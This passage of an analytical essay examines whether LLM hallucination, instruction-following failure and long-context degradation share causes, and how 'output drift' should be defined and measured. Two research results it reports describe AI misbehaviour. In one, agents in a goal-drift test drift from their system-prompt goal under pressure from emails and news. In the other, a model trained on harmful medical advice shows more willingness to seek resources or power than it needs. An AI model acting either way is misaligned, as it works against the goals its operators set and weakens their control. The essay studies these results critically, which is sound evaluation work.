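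This doesn't show that instruction-following failure is correlated with long-context degradation, because AA-LCR doesn't include the same questions with short documents for comparison. Suppose one model gets 80 percent of questions right with short documents and 70 percent with long ones, while another gets 50 percent right with both. The first would score higher on a test like AA-LCR, even though only its accuracy falls with longer documents.

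None of the ten benchmarks reports a hallucination rate. Several test knowledge, but a low accuracy score can come from false answers or from abstentions.

The general factor may also largely reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined scores on 19 tasks, mostly reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from parameter count. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, and other differences, such as better training data, may explain much of the rest. A factor of this kind indicates which models are better overall but doesn't identify a particular weakness they share.

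Models can also get low scores on the same test for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues had ten models search for tokens hidden in boxes, with the full history of moves in the context. When the game used images, the stronger models' mistakes were more often moves that the history should have ruled out, such as reopening an empty box. Weaker models more often chose boxes that didn't exist or gave answers the software couldn't read.

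### Where hallucination departs from the pattern

In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) used three factors to analyse the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from six benchmarks. Mathematics questions depended mainly on one factor, and two tests of common sense on another. TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, depended most strongly on the third. This suggests that avoiding misconceptions is partly separate from being good at mathematics or common sense.

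The separation is partly a result of the method. Huang and Gu chose three factors because that number gave a stable and interpretable result. They then applied a Varimax rotation, which redistributes the loadings so that each question depends mainly on as few factors as possible. Rotation doesn't change how well the factors fit the data, so another rotation, perhaps one with a general factor, would fit equally well. TruthfulQA covers only one kind of hallucination, and none of the six benchmarks tests long contexts or compliance with constraints.

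Figures from Artificial Analysis show more directly that a general score can be a poor predictor of how often a model hallucinates. The table compares its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Artificial Analysis published the Intelligence Index scores in September 2026. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

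| Model | General score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 92% |

The four leading models' general scores are within five points of each other, but their hallucination rates range from 50 to 92 percent, even though AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 of the index. Four leading models aren't enough to show how the two measures are related across all models. But a low general score doesn't imply a high hallucination rate either, since the very small LFM3-1.7B has a low rate.

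The mismatch arises partly because the hallucination rate also depends on how often a model answers when it is uncertain. Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher because it answered more often in such cases.

Instruction following also varies widely among models with similar general scores. According to Ai2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 57 on the general index in May 2026 but differed by at least 18 points on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training models for coding and tool use rarely improves their instruction following.

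This is compatible with IFBench's high loading in the analysis of 156 models. When a sample includes both weak and strong models, differences in overall quality mostly determine the correlations. The effects of particular training choices are easier to see among models of similar quality. Roig found the same pattern, with a clear correlation between grounding and fabrication across all models and almost none among the best.

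### Compliance and accuracy in the same replies

A model's average scores don't show whether its failures occur together. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) measured compliance and accuracy in the same replies. Nine models had to explain eight concepts, such as recursion and photosynthesis, in exactly 35 words. Baxi shortened the prompts in steps, from about 135 words to about two, and three judge models rated each reply for accuracy and compliance with the word limit.

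The two ratings had a correlation of 0.193, with a p-value of 0.084, meaning that if the ratings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 8 percent of the time. Baxi concludes that compliance and accuracy are independent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.025 to 0.396, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

Noisy ratings may have hidden a stronger link, because random errors in ratings pull a correlation towards zero. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judges reached 0.90 for compliance but only 0.25 for accuracy. The task also left little room for factual errors, since every model averaged more than 8 out of 10 for accuracy. Compliance with one word limit is also weak evidence of how models handle other kinds of constraint.

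The paper is also inconsistent. Nine models and eight concepts make 72 combinations, but the correlation is based on 81, and the charts include models missing from the main list. The result is at most weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

In Baxi's study, compliance and accuracy are closely related across the nine models but only weakly related across individual combinations of model and concept. The correlation between the models' average compliance and average accuracy, calculated from the study's table of results, is 0.94. The three reasoning models have the highest compliance scores and are among the four most accurate.

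### How unrelated failures can correlate

These two correlations can both be right. As in the example at the start, suppose a weaker version of the support assistant exceeds its bullet limit in 40 percent of replies and invents a fact in 40 percent, while a stronger one does each in 10 percent, with the two failures independent within each version. If each answers 1,000 questions, the counts are:

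| | Both failures | Too many bullets only | Invented fact only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 160 | 240 | 240 | 360 |
| Stronger | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Combined | 170 | 330 | 330 | 1,170 |

Within each version of the assistant, invented facts are equally common in replies with too many bullets and in those within the limit. But in the combined data, 34 percent of the replies with too many bullets contain an invented fact (170 of 500), compared with 22 percent of the others (330 of 1,500). The failures seem linked only because most of the replies with too many bullets come from the weaker version, which also invents facts more often.

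Average scores can also hide a real link. If the stronger version's 100 inventions all occurred in the 100 replies with too many bullets, both of its failure rates would still be 10 percent. To find such a link, a tester needs both results for every reply from one model, on questions of about equal difficulty.

### Signs of hallucination inside a model

A common cause might be visible in a model's internal activity. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for signs of hallucination in attention. They treated tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the connections between them, and measured how widely each token's attention was spread and how much of it went to the token itself. They trained a simple classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these measurements.

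Jalilifard and colleagues tested four models on two sets of short questions. With the basic set of measurements, the classifier's AUC was between 73.5 and 85.3 percent. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50 percent. They conclude that hallucination is associated with "impaired context sharing" among tokens.

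The term covers nearly opposite patterns, which makes the possible link to long-context degradation less clear. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was spread more thinly during hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens instead attended more to themselves. The prompts were also short, so they didn't test how the models handle long documents.

The attention patterns could result from the model not knowing the answer, and Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from impaired sharing. They also did not test whether changing the attention reduces hallucination. To test for a weakness common to all three failures, researchers would need to find the same internal sign when a model breaks a format rule or fails in a long context, and then show that correcting it reduces each failure.

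Even for hallucination alone, a general internal sign has been hard to find. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a model's internal activity. One of the best, ReDeEP, had an AUC of about 73 percent on RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data.

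People had marked as hallucinated 86 percent of the texts that Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data, 52 percent of its answers and 46 percent of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignored the model's internal activity and labelled every text written from structured data as a hallucination. Its AUC was 71 percent, almost as high as ReDeEP's. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP's AUC ranged from 40 to 64 percent. Much of ReDeEP's success may have come from recognising the type of task.

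The detectors also failed on new data. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, their AUC on another dataset, SQuAD, was between 48 and 55 percent, close to guessing. These results don't support the idea of a single internal state behind all hallucinations, let alone behind all three failures, though a better detector might still find a general sign of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend studying narrower, clearly defined kinds of hallucination instead.

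### Do the failures have common theoretical roots?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that five limitations, including hallucination and poor use of long contexts, come from the same three mathematical sources: problems that no algorithm can solve, too few training examples, and limited capacity to store information. Instruction-following failure is not one of the five.

One of its theorems states that every model must hallucinate. The proof assigns a number to every possible model and every possible input. It then defines the correct answer to each input as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once.

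Because the proof defines the truth to disagree with the models, it doesn't show how often a real model will misstate a refund deadline. It also doesn't account for abstention. A model that always says "I don't know" would be useless, but it would never assert anything false.

According to another theorem, every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, but the published proof contains an error. The proof assigns input k to model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one input. Assigning inputs in a sequence that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof, but the limits described above would still apply.

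The proposed underlying causes don't explain why a support assistant writes five bullets when its instructions call for three. An algorithm can easily count to three, and following the rule requires no rare facts and almost no storage. Limits that apply to every model also don't explain why one model has a hallucination rate of 50 percent and another 92 percent.

A common cause is more plausible for hallucination and long-context degradation, because a shortage of training examples could contribute to both. A model may have seen a person's birthday only once, and it may have had little training on tokens that are very far apart. But these gaps are in different parts of the training data, and filling one would not necessarily fill the other. More long documents, for example, would not teach the model the birthday. The paper also attributes long-context problems to the way attention weights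 shrink as tokens are added, which does not depend on whether the training data contained a fact.

### Three candidate causes

More specific causes are easier to test. A model may use its context poorly, guess when it lacks knowledge, or give the wrong priority to competing demands. The table shows which failures each of these could explain:

| Failure | Poor use of context | Guessing | Wrong priority |
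|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a 30-day deadline when the manual says 14 | Yes | Only if it missed the passage | Yes, if it favours what it learned in training |
| Invents a deadline that the manual doesn't give | If it loses track of the rule against this | Yes | Yes, if it favours a complete answer |
| Gives a wrong birthday from memory | No | Yes | If it was told to abstain when unsure |
| Follows a rule at turn 1 but not at turn 40 | Yes | No | Yes, if later messages compete with the rule |
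| Writes five bullets instead of three | If it loses track of the limit | No | Yes |

Poor use of context is the best explanation for long-context degradation and can also cause the other two failures. A model can use context poorly even after finding the information it needs. In another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, models had to work out a hidden rule for matching cards. When weaker models were given images, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or returning to a rule that earlier feedback had ruled out. Similarly, the models in Zhu and Yuan's study sometimes broke rules that they could restate. But poor use of context can't explain why a model gives a wrong birthday in reply to a one-line question.

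Guessing explains that error well, along with many fabrications. It also explains why a model might break a rule that it must admit when it doesn't know something. It doesn't explain why a model writes extra bullets, or why models did worse on problems in long contexts even when they could recite all the evidence.

Many instruction-following failures happen because the model gives priority to the wrong instruction, and Baxi's study includes an experiment on this. Using prompts of about 27 words, Baxi removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" replies. Compliance with the word limit improved in 71 of 72 cases. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism, for example, shrank from 149 words to 24. The request for detail had evidently contributed to the long replies.

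This experiment changed only the prompt, so it can't show what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributed to the violations. Baxi nevertheless calls it an "RLHF ablation" and concludes that RLHF is their main cause. The scoring also looks doubtful. The limit was exactly 35 words, and a 24-word reply should get only 4 or 5 points out of 10 on Baxi's own scale, yet Baxi describes it as nearly perfect.

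Wrong priority explains an error only if the competing demands can be identified and changed, as they could be in Baxi's experiment. Defined more broadly, it can seem to explain everything. Without that test, saying that a model invents a birthday because it puts answering ahead of accuracy only redescribes the error. For a birthday question with no other instructions, guessing is the simpler explanation.

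The causes can also combine, which could link the failures without a single weakness behind them. Suppose a support assistant overlooks the refund deadline in the manual in 10 percent of short conversations and 40 percent of long ones. It guesses in half of those cases, and its guesses are always wrong. It then gives a false deadline in 5 percent of short conversations and 20 percent of long ones, so hallucination increases with length.

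If training reduced guessing from half of these cases to a tenth, the false deadlines would fall to 1 and 4 percent. But the assistant would still miss the deadline in 40 percent of long conversations, so the long-context problem would be as bad as before. Improving its use of the manual would reduce both problems, but wouldn't help when the manual gave no deadline.

A tester could find out which causes matter for a real assistant by making one change at a time, such as shortening the conversation, rewarding the assistant for admitting that it doesn't know, or removing a customer's request for more detail. If a single weakness were responsible for all three failures, correcting it should reduce them all. Remedies tested so far have had narrower or mixed effects, such as the instruction that made GPT-5 mini fabricate less but miss more answers that were in the text.

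## What output drift should mean

An operator who says a support assistant's output has "drifted" may mean that it changed after an update, that it differs each time the same question is asked, or that the assistant stops following its rules late in a conversation. Researchers use the word just as loosely. To interpret a claim about drift, a reader needs to know what changes, what it is compared with, and along which axis it changes.

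In machine learning, the word has long described a change in the world. "Concept drift" means that a model's answers no longer fit because the thing it was trained to recognise has changed. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the example of facial recognition software that had to cope with masks during the coronavirus pandemic. For language models, the main uses are now these:

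| Kind of drift | What changes | Compared with | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between versions | Answers to fixed questions | An earlier version | Updates |
| Between runs | Wording, figures or citations | Other runs of the same prompt | Repetition |
| Language drift | The language of the model's output | Human language | Training |
| Goal drift | An agent's actions | Its actions in an undisturbed run | Steps in a task |
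| Context drift | Next-token probabilities | Another model | Turns |
| Intent drift | How well the output fits the request | The user's current request | The user's revisions |

Output drift can occur along an axis other than time. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses "drift" for answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a question is rephrased.

### Versions and repeated runs

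*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and reply with code only. The share of replies that worked without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70 percent of the June replies worked, compared with 52 percent in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming and worse at following the instruction, so the direction of the drift depends on which ability a tester measures.

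The researchers also measured how much answers vary by chance. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27 percent of answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8 percent of answers differed for March and 7.0 percent for June, so most of the change came from the update.

Such a change is not always for the worse. On a medical exam, 12.2 percent of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only about 4 points, because the new version corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the probability that an update changes the type of response, for example from an answer to an abstention. It notes that such a change may be an improvement and that the measure misses changes in content. If an update led the assistant to give a refund deadline of 30 days instead of the correct 14, the measure would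 not count the change, because both replies are answers.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a study of financial tasks, uses "output drift" for differences between runs of the same prompt. At a temperature of 0, two small models gave identical output in all 16 runs, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had a consistency of only 12.5 percent. The paper also defines "factual drift" as a difference in citations or figures between two runs. Because this measure doesn't compare either run with the truth, an assistant that gave the same wrong deadline 16 times would have no factual drift, while one that gave the right deadline 15 times and the wrong one once would have some.

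In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) divides the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o mini scored 24 percent, which would be about seven distinct replies in 30 runs, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 9 percent. The measure never reaches zero, since even 30 identical replies would score 3 percent (1/30). Nicholson acknowledges that it also counts a harmless change of wording as a new reply.

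### Training, goals and requests

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and a model's output. They prove that training that rewards only correct final answers sets no upper limit on this drift, unlike training on fixed examples.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities of human language exactly, so the experiments measured language drift indirectly. They tested how well other models could guess a model's final answer from part of its written reasoning. For two of three small models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after training on examples. Reasoning that is hard to follow can still lead to a correct answer, so language drift does not imply hallucination.

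Goal drift concerns actions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one condition, the system prompt told them to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed them towards profit. The drift score is the proportion of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the proportion it invests that way under pressure. If the proportion falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

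A run that does better than the undisturbed one scores zero instead of a negative number. This can make chance variation look like drift. If an agent did 0.1 better in half of its runs and 0.1 worse in the other half, its average score would be 0.05 even though it had no tendency to drift.

In a harder condition, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero for its purchases in all 240 runs, even after about 90,000 tokens. But on another measure, whether it sold the high-emission shares it already held, its drift score reached 0.72 in the most difficult version. So even within one study, whether an agent appears to drift can depend on what is measured.

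Arike and colleagues also tested whether length caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a message of equal length that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's replies in that phase with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their earlier replies, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

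In the intent drift that Zhang and colleagues study, the output stays the same when it should change. The user revises a request, but parts of the old request still affect the result. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.778 when users gave the final request in one message and 0.469 when they reached it through revisions. In a control with the same number of turns but no revisions, it was 0.734, so the extra turns alone account for only 0.044 of the 0.309 drop. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) uses "user intent drift" for the user's revision itself rather than the model's failure to follow it.

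### Drift as distance from another model

*Drift No More?* offers the most developed mathematical account of drift over a conversation. It compares a tested model with GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. At each turn t, both models read the same conversation and assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. If the tested model gives token y a probability of q(y) and GPT-4.1 gives it p(y), the drift at that turn is the KL divergence

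D(t) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)],

summed over all tokens. Sullivan and Koller also use KL divergence, but in the other direction. They average over what people would write, whereas this formula averages over what the tested model would write, so the two kinds of values are not comparable.

The paper then describes how the divergence changes from turn to turn:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

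The function g is the model's systematic tendency to move towards or away from the reference, and the correction is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence fluctuates around a stable equilibrium instead of growing without limit.

To estimate this level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

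D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

At equilibrium, the average change is zero, so D = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they found a = 29.202 and b = −1.432, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. With reminders of the goal, a was 42.927 and b was −2.444, which lowers the equilibrium to 17.6.

These figures appear to come from an artificial eight-turn task. The model had to rewrite a passage in three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user made increasingly contrary requests, such as for a personal anecdote. The researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

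In a more realistic test, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in all three models. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that drift is a "controllable equilibrium phenomenon" rather than an inevitable decay.

### How strong the evidence for an equilibrium is

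Eight turns give only seven changes to fit the line to, which is too few to establish what happens in long conversations. In SEQUOR, where conversations had 50 turns, compliance with constraints did decline.

The negative values of b are also only weak evidence that a force pulls the model back. Suppose the divergence varies randomly around 15 and each turn is independent of the last. After a value of 18, the next value will be 15 on average, a change of −3. After a value of 12, the average change is +3. A line through these points has a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 15, even though nothing is pulling the divergence back. The fitted slope for LLaMA-3.1-70B is −1.05, almost exactly what such noise would produce.

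The slope of −2.444 for the smaller model with reminders raises a different problem. Under the paper's own equation, it would make the divergence swing ever more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there. Each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 plus the slope, or −1.444. A divergence that starts 1 point above 17.6 would be about 1.4 points below it after one turn, 2.1 above it after two and 3.0 below it after three.

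With reminders, the estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B but fell for the smaller model. With so few turns, neither change is strong evidence of what reminders do. The customer conversations are better evidence, since divergence fell and ratings improved for every model.

Using GPT-4.1 as the standard causes further problems. Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself should give a divergence close to zero, and the paper reports a value below 0.05. But it also reports an equilibrium for GPT-4.1 of about 0.7 in one place and 1.8 in another. More importantly, a model that followed every rule in its own words would show some drift, while one that made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1 with the same probabilities would show none.

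KL divergence also gives the same score to a falsehood and a change of style. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1 as the number of days in the refund deadline, while the tested model does the reverse. The divergence is then

0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

If the two models disagree equally strongly about whether to write "must" or "should", the divergence is again 1.76. The researchers don't treat GPT-4.1 as the truth, so they add the judge's ratings and a measure of similarity in meaning. In the artificial task, checking the rules directly is more informative because it shows which rule the model broke and when it recovered. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded a 130-word limit at turns 2 and 3, then returned to 125 words after a reminder.

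### Errors, levels and changes

If the support assistant invents a refund deadline in its first reply, it has made an error, but nothing has drifted. If it invents an answer to 6 percent of unanswerable questions at turn 1 and at turn 40, the 6 percent is a level. Drift over the conversation is the difference between two levels:

drift = failure rate at turn 40 − failure rate at turn 1

Drift is zero here, so a system that monitored only drift would never raise an alarm, even though a 6 percent fabrication rate may be unacceptable.

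This is also why long-context degradation differs in kind from hallucination and instruction-following failure. Those two terms describe what is wrong with a reply. The rate of either may change with context length, as may the rate of other mistakes, such as overlooking a deadline in the manual. An operator who listed all three as types of drift would double-count any additional deadlines the model invented at turn 40, as both hallucination and long-context degradation.

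Measuring a change in a model's output doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be error accumulation, competing requests from the customer, or state integrity collapse, in which the model breaks a rule it can still restate.

### The case for a broad label

One option is to call all three problems "output drift". This would give customers and staff a simple way to report that an assistant has gone off course, which they often notice before anyone knows why. Whatever the cause, the first response may also be to save the conversation, start a new one and check whether the model or its instructions have changed. Staff who had to choose an exact category might choose the wrong one, or not report an incident that fitted none.

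The label is less useful for finding the cause of a problem or measuring it. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, for example, classifies "semantic drift", a decline in text quality as the text gets longer, as a type of hallucination. But a long answer can also get worse by repeating itself or ignoring the requested format, and checking its facts wouldn't fix either problem.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures of an agent's behaviour into a single index, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures include the consistency of replies, tool use and how often people have to intervene. An alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three periods in a row. Human intervention is one of three measures that share a weight of 0.20, so it contributes about 0.067. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, too high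 to set off the alarm.

In practice, an agent that constantly needed correcting would probably do worse on other measures too. The index also uses the agent's own first 20 interactions as its baseline, so an agent that invented deadlines from the start could have a perfect score for stability. Rath's results come entirely from simulations, so they don't show how well the index would detect problems in a working system.

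### A narrow term for conversations

A second option is to reserve "output drift" for change over a conversation. This would separate the assistant's usual errors from those that become more frequent by turn 40. It would also match how *Drift No More?* and similar studies use the word.

But this definition would exclude the study with "output drift" in its title, which concerns repeated runs. It would also exclude changes after an update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where a provider changes how it delivers a model under the same name, from "product drift", where it replaces or withdraws the model. An operator might see the same increase in broken rules after an update as over a long conversation, and it would be odd to call only one of them drift.

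Restricting "drift" to changes within a conversation still leaves out what changed. Stating the property, the reference point and the axis of change is more useful than restricting the term to one axis. In "the share of replies over the bullet limit rose between turn 1 and turn 40", the property is the share of replies over the limit, the reference point is turn 1 and the axis is the turns of the conversation. With these details, "drift" can describe changes between versions or runs just as clearly.

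### Separate rates for the same task

The third option is to measure each failure separately at several conversation lengths, keeping the task the same. Suppose a tester has 500 questions that the manual doesn't answer. The tester asks the support assistant each question at turns 1, 10, 20 and 40 of conversations with the same manual and the same three-bullet limit. For each reply, the tester records whether it contains an invented answer and whether it exceeds the limit.

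The rule about admitting that the manual has no answer is left out of the second count, because every fabrication would break it and so count twice. The table gives invented results for this assistant, A, and for a second one, B:

| Turn | A: fabrication | A: over the limit | B: fabrication | B: over the limit | Average of the two rates, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
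| 10 | 6% | 9% | 9% | 6% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 6% | 11.5% |
| 40 | 6% | 30% | 30% | 6% | 18% |

A combined score based on the average would rise from 4 to 18 percent for both assistants. It would show that something gets worse, but not that assistant A is no more likely to invent an answer at turn 40 than at turn 1. Software that trims replies to three bullets could fix most of A's decline but would not help with B's, which requires checking claims against the manual.

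The combined score also counts the two failures equally, even though an invented deadline could cost a customer a refund and two extra bullets are only annoying. For assistant A, the constant 6 percent may therefore be a more serious problem than the rise from 2 to 30 percent.

Measuring the share of replies with at least one failure wouldn't solve this. At turn 40, that share could be anywhere from 30 percent, if every fabrication occurs in a reply that is also over the limit, to 36 percent, if none does. Both assistants would again fall within the same range.

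With more measures, a combined score can hide a decline almost completely. If assistant A had ten failure rates and one rose by 28 points while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2.8 points.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found something similar after training a small model on harmful medical advice and testing its behaviour on seven dimensions. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the range of chance, but the share fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power than it needed. Kaplan chose this dimension after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but a new set of questions still showed a fall of 12 points.

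*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar problem with updates. In a small manual test, some Claude versions broke format rules that others followed, for instance by adding explanations to a reply that should have contained only code. Overall correctness scores did not reveal these failures.

Separate rates need enough data to be reliable. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference except by chance. He then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For a fabrication rate of 6 percent and 500 independent replies at each length, the standard error of the difference is

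√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points, so the smallest detectable change is about 4.2 points. If the tester finds 6 percent at both turn 1 and turn 40, the true rate could still have changed by a few points. Halving the detectable change would take four times as many questions. The rise from 2 to 30 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

The settings must also stay the same. In another of Kaplan's experiments, three-quarters of the training examples were harmful. When the model answered directly, its share of acceptable answers on the same dimension was 30 points lower than after harmless training. When it reasoned first, the difference was about 1 point. If the support assistant answered directly at turn 1 but reasoned first at turn 40, a tester could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of length.

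A control with the same number of neutral turns, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, helps separate the effect of length from the effect of the earlier turns' content. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also gives models the complete task in a single message, to check whether the task is difficult even without a conversation.

This approach takes more work than reporting a single score, and an operator doesn't need it for every complaint. "Drift" can remain the everyday word for an assistant that seems to have gone off course. In a test report, it should refer only to a measured change, and the report should include the property, reference, axis and starting level. For assistant A, the report would show that the share of replies over the bullet limit rose from 2 percent at turn 1 to 30 percent at turn 40, while fabrication stayed at 6 percent.
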